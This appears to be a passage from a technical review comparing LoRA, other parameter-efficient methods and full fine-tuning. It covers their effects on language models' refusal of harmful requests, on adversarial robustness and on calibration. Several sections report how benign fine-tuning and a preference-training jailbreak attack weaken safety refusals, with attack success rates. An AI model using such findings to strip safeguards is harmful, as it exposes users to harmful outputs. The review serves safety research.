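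A range of nine points is too small to explain the 73-point gap that Guo and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it could explain many of the smaller differences in this literature. For example, when Li and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave more harmful responses at rank 32 (31.7%) than at rank 16 (23.7%), but the other three models gave fewer. *SPQR* (2025) offers some support for an effect of rank, though in text-to-image models. It reports that LoRA training on harmless data damaged safety less than full fine-tuning did, and that higher ranks did more damage than lower ones.

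### LoRA can still cause a substantial loss

Li and colleagues trained four aligned models on Alpaca for one epoch and counted unsafe answers to part of AdvBench. Their results count against any general claim that LoRA protects refusal. The last two columns give the results at two LoRA ranks.

| Model | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
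| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, so it shows that LoRA does harm but not whether it does less harm than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of the 7B Llama 2 on Alpaca produced harmful response rates of 16.1% in Qi and colleagues' early experiment and 18.5% in Kwak and colleagues'. These rates are lower than LoRA's, but they come from different judges and training settings, and Qi and colleagues counted only the worst answers. They give no sign that LoRA is much safer for this model and dataset.

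The loss of safety also depends on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on 15,000 commonsense questions, LoRA raised the share of harmful answers to only 5.8–8.5%, with no steady trend from rank 16 to rank 64.

In other experiments, most of the models showed no loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to train small Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, and averaged the results over several settings. Harmfulness rose in a one-billion-weight Llama model, stayed about the same in both eight-billion-weight models, and fell in a four-billion-weight Qwen model that had started with a high harmfulness score. Accuracy on the new task rose in nearly all cases, so a failure to learn doesn't fully explain why harmfulness didn't rise in the last three models, though the two largest improved less. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle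 of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless training with ordinary LoRA raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

The few other direct comparisons with full fine-tuning are also mixed. In their work on curvature, Springer and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model both ways on four harmless datasets, then rated the models' harmfulness. On average, harmfulness rose about 94% less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning for Llama, but only 9% less for Qwen. After training on maths problems, Qwen was more harmful with LoRA. Guo and colleagues, however, found that LoRA protected Qwen far better than Llama after training on 5,000 examples. The two studies used different generations and sizes of both models, so LoRA's benefit doesn't seem to be consistent within a model family. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tests an attack designed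 to weaken refusal through preference training on harmless data, and reports a success rate of 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning in which a small extra network generates the artificial words. They trained four aligned models of seven or eight billion weights on two collections of ordinary conversations, using up to six combinations of data, training method, learning rate and number of epochs. With three repeats, this produced 264 models. They measured the share of safe answers to HEx-PHI.

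Across all the models analysed, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but the methods differed widely. The median change in safety was higher for LoRA and IA3 than for prompt tuning and P-tuning, which tended to reduce safety. In pairwise tests, IA3 did better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did better than P-tuning. IA3 was also the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 10.9 for P-tuning.

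The effects also depended on the starting model.

| Starting model | Safe answers before | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 93.9% | Little change with any method |
| Gemma | 92.1% | Significant average decline; worse with both prompt-based methods |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83.9% | Slight average improvement; decline with P-tuning |
| Mistral | 55.2% | Frequent improvement with LoRA and IA3; large drops with P-tuning |

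Mistral's developers said it had no moderation mechanism, so it had little safety training to lose. Its improvement with LoRA and IA3 may come from the good example answers in the conversations rather than from any protection these methods offer.

Prompt tuning changes none of the network's weights, yet it tended to make models less safe, so a developer can't infer from unchanged weights that refusal is intact. The method trains artificial words that come before every request, much like a system prompt, and Peng and colleagues' experiments had already shown that refusal can depend heavily on the system prompt. Removing the artificial words would fully restore the original model and its refusals, whereas full fine-tuning can't be undone this way.

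IA3's good result may partly reflect how little it changed the models. Its multipliers start at 1, and common optimizers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update. At a rate of 0.00002, a multiplier could move only to about 0.98 or 1.02 in 1,000 updates. Taraghi and colleagues compared the methods at the same settings without matching how much each learned of the task, so the most consistent method may also have learned the least.

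Unlike Kwak and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, they found that varying the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.001 had little effect on safety. But before the analysis they removed 10 models that could no longer generate text properly and 19 that had become much worse at conversation. The first 10 came mainly from high learning rates or from particular combinations of method and dataset, so the remaining models may understate the harm a high rate can do. None of these models was fully fine-tuned, so the study ranks parameter-efficient methods against each other but does not show whether any of them is safer than full fine-tuning.

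### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same task score by changing the weights in quite different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the difference through the *singular value decomposition*, which expresses any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern v in its input and produces an output in the direction u, with strength set by the singular value σ. The vectors u and v are called singular vectors. The parts with the largest singular values affect the matrix's output most.

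After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest singular vectors closely matched one from the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest were unlike any original one. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

largest cosine between y and any original singular vector < ε

where ε is a threshold chosen by the researcher. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike all the original ones when those cover every direction in the space. But a vector spread equally over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

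Low rank may produce intruders because it concentrates a change in fewer directions. If a change of length 1 spreads evenly over r perpendicular directions, its strength in each is 1/√r, which is 0.25 at rank 16 and about 0.016 if the change uses all 4,096 directions. The rank-16 change is 16 times as strong in each direction it uses, so it is more likely to be among the strongest parts of the matrix. Consistent with this, intruders disappeared at rank 2,048 in Llama 2 models trained on maths.

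### Forgetting on one task and over several

On a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model from Meta, on six classification tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words in ordinary text. LoRA forgot less on all six, and both methods reached equivalent accuracy, so LoRA's advantage here can't come from having learned less.

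How much LoRA forgot depended on the settings. At high learning rates, it produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The number of intruders correlated with the amount of forgetting (rank correlation 0.97 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama 2), but not significantly with task accuracy. With the scale α fixed at 8, models reached the same task performance as with α set to twice the rank, but forgot much more.

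One way to test whether intruders cause forgetting is to weaken the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered task accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. Weakening a neighbouring singular vector inherited from the original model made forgetting worse.

The experiment shows that intruders contribute to forgetting, but comparing them with inherited vectors exaggerates how much they differ from the rest of LoRA's change. Weakening an inherited vector should cause forgetting because it carries some of the model's earlier abilities. An intruder comes largely from fine-tuning, so weakening it partly returns the model to its original weights. Interpolation shows that this can restore lost abilities with little loss of performance on the fine-tuned task. A better control would have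 shrunk the rest of LoRA's change by an equal amount.

LoRA's advantage reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each finished adapter into the weights before starting a new one. At every rank, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task had added more intruder dimensions. Merging also lets the total change exceed the rank of any one adapter, since six adapters of rank 8 can together make a change of rank 48.

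None of these experiments measured refusal, and RoBERTa had no safety training. If refusal behaves like other early abilities, a company that updates its chatbot every month by training and merging a new adapter could lose LoRA's protection, even if each update seems harmless when tested alone. Keeping a separate adapter for each task would prevent the updates from accumulating.

### How much protection LoRA offers

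On a small harmless dataset, LoRA with commonly used settings probably harms refusal much less than full fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Guo and colleagues found gaps of 49 to 73 points across two models and three levels of safety training, far too large for random seeds to explain. The result is a reliable comparison of those particular recipes. LoRA's advantage was smaller after 5,000 examples, and almost absent for Qwen in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

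LoRA would probably keep some of its advantage if both methods had learned the task equally well, but the evidence for this is only moderate. It comes mostly from RoBERTa, which forgot less with LoRA at equal accuracy, and forgetting how to predict ordinary text may not be a good guide to losing refusals. The size of the remaining advantage is unknown, and it could be tens of points for one model and nothing for another, because none of these experiments combined separately tuned learning rates, equal task scores, many seeds and a measurement of refusal.

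We have little reason to expect LoRA to be safer than full fine-tuning after long training, at a high learning rate or over a series of merged adapters. The method may also matter less than how carefully a developer uses it. Kwak and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly and got the attack success rate down to 4.6%, while Li and colleagues' ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca left the same model at 23.7% or more. The datasets and judges differed, so we can't rank the methods from these figures, but they make it plausible that careful full fine-tuning can be safer than careless LoRA.

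## Adversarial robustness after fine-tuning

Aligned models already refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, which can weaken those refusals, but most pretrained models have almost no adversarial robustness. Any robustness in the finished model may therefore have developed during fine-tuning. A few developers train the starting model to resist attacks, and ordinary fine-tuning can then destroy that resistance. The fine-tuning method that looks best in a study depends heavily on whether the starting model was trained this way.

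### The rise and fall during training

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li and colleagues started with ViT-Base, an image classifier that was pretrained on 14 million labeled pictures and had no defence against attacks. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, a collection of bird species and a collection of dog breeds. They used seven methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters, IA3, BitFit (which trains only the constants, or "biases", that layers add to their outputs), Compacter (a more compact kind of adapter) and linear probing (which trains only a new output layer).

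Their attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture. The attack searched for the most damaging change in 15 small steps. They attacked the model every 50 updates early in training, because robustness can peak and fall within the first few epochs.

On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% and later fell to about 10% with full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and BitFit alike, though the fall was slightly more gradual with LoRA and adapters. Accuracy rose partly because a new task needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights, so the model at first gets almost every picture wrong, attacked or not. The later fall was a real loss of robustness. Ordinary accuracy was at most about 90% at the peak, so the model still recognized under attack at least 28% of the pictures it could recognize without one. By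 the end, that share was only about 11%.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of features a model learns. Some features that predict the label are hard to disturb, while others predict it almost as well but change completely when an attacker slightly alters the pixels. In their account, the model first adapts its pretrained features to the new task, which improves both scores, and then gains the last few points of accuracy from fragile features. The fall was steeper for bird species and dog breeds than for CIFAR-10, as one would expect if fine distinctions rely more on fragile features. However, Li and colleagues did not measure which features the models used.

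They also offer a mathematical argument, which contains an error. A classifier adds up d weak features, each equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Fine-tuning doubles the weight on k of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires

η ≥ 2.33/√(d + k)

so a method that changes more weights could rely on weaker features. This treats the two halves of a doubled feature as if their noise were independent. Doubling a feature really multiplies its variance by four, and the requirement becomes

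η ≥ 2.33√(d + 3k)/(d + k)

For full fine-tuning, k = d, and the corrected formula gives 2.33/√d, the same as with no fine-tuning, because doubling every weight can't change whether the sum is positive or negative. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be the most fragile method.

### Seven methods compared

Li and colleagues compared methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against robustness. The curve for each run passes through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, and a perfect model would score 1.

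| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

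They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit leads by a wide margin on the CIFAR datasets, but Compacter beats it by only 0.01 on each of the other three, and the table gives no range over repeated runs. According to the table, Compacter is 24% above average on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above average on the dogs dataset, but the abstract gives the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on four datasets, while adapters did so on only two.

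Learning rates may explain some of the differences. The paper lists 0.00001 for BitFit on Caltech-256 and 0.0005 for LoRA. The area also reflects the best checkpoints of a run, so a method can score well even if its final model is fragile.

### Feature distortion

An older explanation of how fine-tuning damages robustness centers on the random output layer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied distribution shift, not attacks. They argued that a random output layer makes large errors at first, and that training corrects them partly by changing the pretrained features, even when those features were already good. The features change for inputs like the training data but much less for other inputs, so the finished output layer fits only the changed features.

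In a small example of this, a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and v starts at zero. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ = 0 in all the training data.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 2, and the model is then correct for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The weight b₂ doesn't change, because no training example involves x₂. The model is now correct on all the training data, but it outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

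If the developer trains the output layer first, v reaches 2 and the error disappears before b₁ can move, so full fine-tuning afterwards does no damage. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so some error remains when full fine-tuning begins, but it is much smaller than it would be without the first stage.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten shifts between training and test pictures. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on pictures like those in training and 59.3% on shifted ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the output layer first and then the whole network raised the averages to 85.7% and 68.9%. On one animal dataset, this order moved the features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

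### What later work found

Later experiments support training the output layer first as a remedy for distribution shift more than for attacks. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that this method also improves accuracy on shifted text. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) also measured accuracy under attack, where the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on only one of three datasets.

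| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Output layer first, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| DomainNet (sketches) | 17.7% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Living-17 (animals) | 23.5% | 15.6% | 21.4% |

Another proposed factor is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to rely on simple cues, such as texture or background, even when more complex ones are more reliable. Preserving the pretrained features doesn't help if the output layer has learned to use the simple ones.

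Linear probing isn't always more accurate than full fine-tuning under distribution shift either. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style of DomainNet image and tested on others, full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%). They used a different starting model from Kumar and colleagues, who had also found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker.

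This kind of feature distortion is also unlikely to be why fine-tuned chatbots stop refusing harmful requests. A chatbot fine-tuned on Alpaca keeps its trained output layer, so no randomly initialized layer sends large errors into the rest of the network.

### Starting from a robust model

*Adversarial training* makes a model robust by attacking its training pictures and teaching it to classify them correctly anyway. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned adversarially pretrained models on ordinary pictures in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. These are the results for Swin, an image transformer, under an attack that could change pixels by up to 8/255. That limit is eight times the one Li and colleagues used, so the scores aren't comparable.

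| Method | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, attacked | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Biases only | 88.5% | 0.8% | 98.8% | 7.1% |
| LoRA | 87.2% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 13.5% |
| Adapters | 87.4% | 3.9% | 98.7% | 4.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 86.6% | 11.5% | 98.4% | 14.6% |
| Linear probing | 85.0% | 47.1% | 90.3% | 21.9% |

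Full fine-tuning removed practically all of the robustness. LoRA and bias-only training lost nearly as much on Caltech-256, even though they train few parameters. Only linear probing kept a large share there, because it leaves the robust features unchanged. Linear probing did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison because it also preserved their starting model's features, which had never been robust.

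A model can also lose robustness without being fine-tuned on a new subject. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studies a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Removing some of the network's weights and then fine-tuning it reduced its robustness much faster than its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training during fine-tuning preserves or restores much more robustness. With it, the fully fine-tuned Swin reached 49.1% accuracy under attack on Caltech-256, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 87.9% to 77.4%. Hua and colleagues then tried training only the output layer on attacked images first, before adversarially training the whole network. Across five datasets, this raised average accuracy under attack from 40.0% to 46.3% and ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0%. Training the output layer first helped here, probably because the network already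 had robust features to preserve.

### Adding robustness to an ordinary model

Adversarial fine-tuning works less well when the starting model was never robust. On Caltech-256, full adversarial fine-tuning brought an ordinary Swin model to only 34.8%, and no parameter-efficient method reached 20%. LoRA failed to learn the task at all. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images, did not help.

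Adversarial fine-tuning can still work with low-rank updates. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put LoRA into more parts of an ordinary image model and added a trainable step that rescales LoRA's input. It trained about 5% as many parameters as full adversarial fine-tuning, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was only 1–2% lower. The dataset may partly explain this result, because standard LoRA also came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 in one of Hua and colleagues' models.

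Researchers working on vision-language models, which process pictures and text, now mostly try to add robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning protects CLIP on more datasets if it uses the same loss as pretraining, which trains the model to match pictures to captions. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes making CLIP's image encoder robust once and placing it inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. This avoids separate adversarial training for every task, but it protects against altered pictures and not altered text.

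### Language models

An attack on a text classifier usually swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tests two such attacks on models that detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Some models were fine-tuned only on 600 examples of the target task, while others were first fine-tuned on 12,000 examples of a different kind of bias. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra round of fine-tuning, not the effect of fine-tuning itself.

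The table gives the share of correct answers that the attacks overturned, averaged over the three tasks from the paper's results.

| Model | Weights | Method | Target task only | With the extra round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | Full | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | Full | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | Full | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Full | 40.6% | 44.7% |
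| GPT-2 | 117 million | Full | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | Full | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | Full | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | LoRA | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | LoRA | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LoRA | 50.0% | 48.8% |

The extra round made nearly every model easier to fool, though it sometimes improved accuracy. On gender bias, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the share of its answers overturned also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%. Within each family, the largest fully fine-tuned model lost less robustness than the smallest.

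With LoRA, the extra round made both Phi-2 and Gemma more robust on political bias but less robust on hate speech. Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only on the models with more than a billion weights, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of model size. Those models were also easier to fool to begin with, so their small changes are less reassuring. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that LoRA did not affect attack success.

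More recently, Alderete and colleagues tested their classifiers of safe and unsafe prompts on WildJailbreak, which mixes plainly worded prompts with ones rewritten to mislead a model. Guessing scores 50%. Their encoder scored 69.6% after full fine-tuning and 63.8% after LoRA, while their decoder scored 56.5% and 54.5%. These runs used the original learning rates. Tuning those rates later closed the encoder's gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA on ordinary prompts, so the rates may explain the gap on WildJailbreak too.

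The decoder's score depended more on what it learned to write than on the fine-tuning method. When it also had to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its score rose to 69.0% with LoRA and 68.7% with full fine-tuning. Using the pretrained output layer instead of a randomly initialized one made little difference, which is some evidence that the random initialization was not the main problem. An eight-billion-parameter model that was prompted but not trained on the task still scored higher, at 73–78%.

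The amount of fine-tuning data also affects robustness. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, trained models with LoRA, adapters and BitFit to sort banking questions, then tested them on questions with swapped words. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than about 1,000 training examples. Some of that drop must come from the models learning the task less well. Adversarial training reduced the drop, and it helped the parameter-efficient methods more than full fine-tuning.

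### Stopping early and changing less

If the starting model was never robust, stopping fine-tuning early can keep some of the robustness that appears during training. On Caltech-256, that means stopping near step 400. The resulting model is less accurate on ordinary inputs. Robustness fell sharply as models gained roughly their last ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, but it stayed fairly stable over the last two points on CIFAR-10. The checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy usually comes after robustness has fallen, so finding the peak in robustness requires attacking the model during training.

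Early stopping is a poor remedy for feature distortion. In the example with two inputs, v never rises above 1.25 during full fine-tuning, so no stopping time gives the right answer for (0, 1). In Kumar and colleagues' tests on real networks, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on the shifted pictures even when they used those pictures to choose the stopping point, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

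Training only the output layer is the safest small update to a model that is already robust. With this method, Swin's ordinary accuracy was 2.9 points lower on Caltech-256 and 8.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 than with full fine-tuning, and on CIFAR-10 it also kept less of its robustness. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that robustness and ordinary accuracy depend partly on different layers in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models, so a more selective update might sacrifice less accuracy.

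Linear probing freezes a model's features and trains only a new output layer. Comparing its ordinary accuracy with that of full fine-tuning takes little compute and can indicate whether freezing the features is worthwhile. Hua and colleagues compared the two methods across 51 models, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The closer linear probing came to full fine-tuning in ordinary accuracy, the better it did in robustness (correlation 0.90). If linear probing learns the task about as well as full fine-tuning, a developer with a robust starting model has little reason to change the other layers.

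## Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can give the same answers as before and still become less reliable, because its confidence may no longer match how often it is right. Someone who double-checks only the low-confidence answers will then miss more errors. Huang et al. and Hu et al. found that alignment damaged calibration in the models they tested, so a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model often starts with one that is already overconfident.

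### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts a model's answers by confidence into groups, usually ten. In each group, the gap is the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

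The *Brier score* instead looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives every answer with 95% confidence and is right 72% of the time. Its ECE is 0.23 and its Brier score is 0.72 × 0.05² + 0.28 × 0.95², or about 0.25. If it gave every answer with 72% confidence, the ECE would be zero, but the Brier score would still be 0.20, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. *AUROC* measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

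Confidence can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens or from a number it states in words, and the two can differ widely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that the aligned Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11 on MMLU when confidence came from the probabilities of the answer letters, and 0.41 when the model stated a percentage.

### Repairing confidence with one number

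The simplest repair divides the log-odds of an answer by a constant T, the *temperature*:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, or a confidence of about 76%. This reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy in the example from 23 points to about 4.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The model appeared badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

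In a choice between two answers, dividing all log-odds by the same number never changes which answer is more probable or how the questions are ranked by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. A single number can't supply missing information about thousands of separate questions, so if this division restores calibration, the model still had that information. This is stronger evidence than the quick return of refusal after ten safety examples, because those examples could have taught the model something new.

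But a model can have a low ECE after its temperature is adjusted even if its confidence is no higher on the questions it gets right. At a temperature of 3.1, the model that gives every answer 95% confidence would give every answer 72%, which is its accuracy, so its ECE would be zero. Kadavath and colleagues used a better test, plotting accuracy at each level of confidence.

With more than two options, changing the temperature keeps the leading answer ahead but can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives its top answer 60% on a question with one other option, and 65% on a question where three other options split the rest evenly. At a temperature of 2.5, the 60% becomes 54% and the 65% becomes 40%.

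### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) found damage from fine-tuning that temperature scaling can't undo. They began with RoBERTa, which is pretrained to fill in missing words. It was well calibrated at this task, with an ECE of 0.027 to 0.075 on seven kinds of text, and remained fairly well calibrated when half the words were missing.

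They then fine-tuned it to judge whether two questions were duplicates. After three epochs, its average confidence was nearly 100% on Wikipedia passages, which have nothing to do with the task, and was lower on real pairs of questions. A temperature high enough to make the model unsure about the passages would make it at least as unsure about most of the question pairs it can judge.

He et al. attribute this to lost pretrained features. After fine-tuning, the network represented texts from different sources much more similarly, so it could no longer separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. To prevent this, they had the model keep predicting missing words in Wikipedia text during fine-tuning, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the pretrained model's predictions. On a related task that used pairs of Twitter messages and that the model had not trained on, the ECE fell from 0.101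 to 0.013. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values instead reduced it only to 0.080.

This supports measuring change in outputs instead of weights, though the result depended on the task. When the model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, pulling the weights back toward their original values gave slightly better calibration on unfamiliar text, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.009 compared with 0.012.

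### Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning

Supervised training and reinforcement learning reward confidence differently. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it gives A with probability q, the average supervised loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for each right answer. A model that answers A 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, but one that always answers A earns 0.60. The reward favors certainty even when the evidence is weak.

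*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration more than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning the pretrained LLaMA-7B on instructions and answers worsened its calibration on three kinds of task. The Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from another language model, did more damage than a more varied set of conversations written by volunteers. Three epochs of RLHF after the Alpaca training added no significant harm.

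The experiment shows that supervised training can damage calibration, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the two were tested under different conditions. The instruction tuning that did the most damage updated every weight, while the RLHF used LoRA, which had also done less damage than full fine-tuning when used for instruction tuning. The RLHF also started from a model that was already poorly calibrated.

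The damage is consistent with the argument about the supervised loss, because that argument assumes that the training data show how often each answer is right, and Alpaca gives only one answer per instruction. A model that sees the same examples for several epochs can lower its training loss by becoming nearly certain of those answers, and this overconfidence could carry over to questions it can't answer. Zhu and colleagues did find that calibration generally worsened with more epochs.

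In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) attribute poor calibration to reinforcement learning and DPO. They trained Qwen3-4B, an aligned model, with three methods on the same data and averaged the results over seven tests.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
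| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly helped, and neither of the other methods raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Only DPO made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative. The results don't show that reinforcement learning damages calibration, because the starting model had already been trained with it. The supervised result is also a favorable case, because the training data covered all seven tests and included practice at judging whether an answer was correct.

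They also showed why overconfidence matters in practice. A program looked up reference documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased searches only from 25% to 31% of questions, because most confidence values were close to zero or one. After supervised training, the same change increased searches from 1.6% to 83.5% of questions, so the developer could use the threshold to control how often the program searched.

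*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six pretrained models with their aligned versions. The training after pretraining raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The comparison treats all of that training as one step, so it can't show which stage caused the increase. The aligned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This raised the measured error partly because the models were tested on all four options of each question. Three of the four are wrong, so higher confidence in every option will usually increase the error.

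Testing practices may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

### Confidence in what an answer means

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a model writes full sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, pretrained models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but aligned models were often overconfident.

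They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and the one with supervised instruction tuning were both better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. This is more direct evidence than Xie and colleagues provide that preference training harms calibration, but it comes from one family of models.

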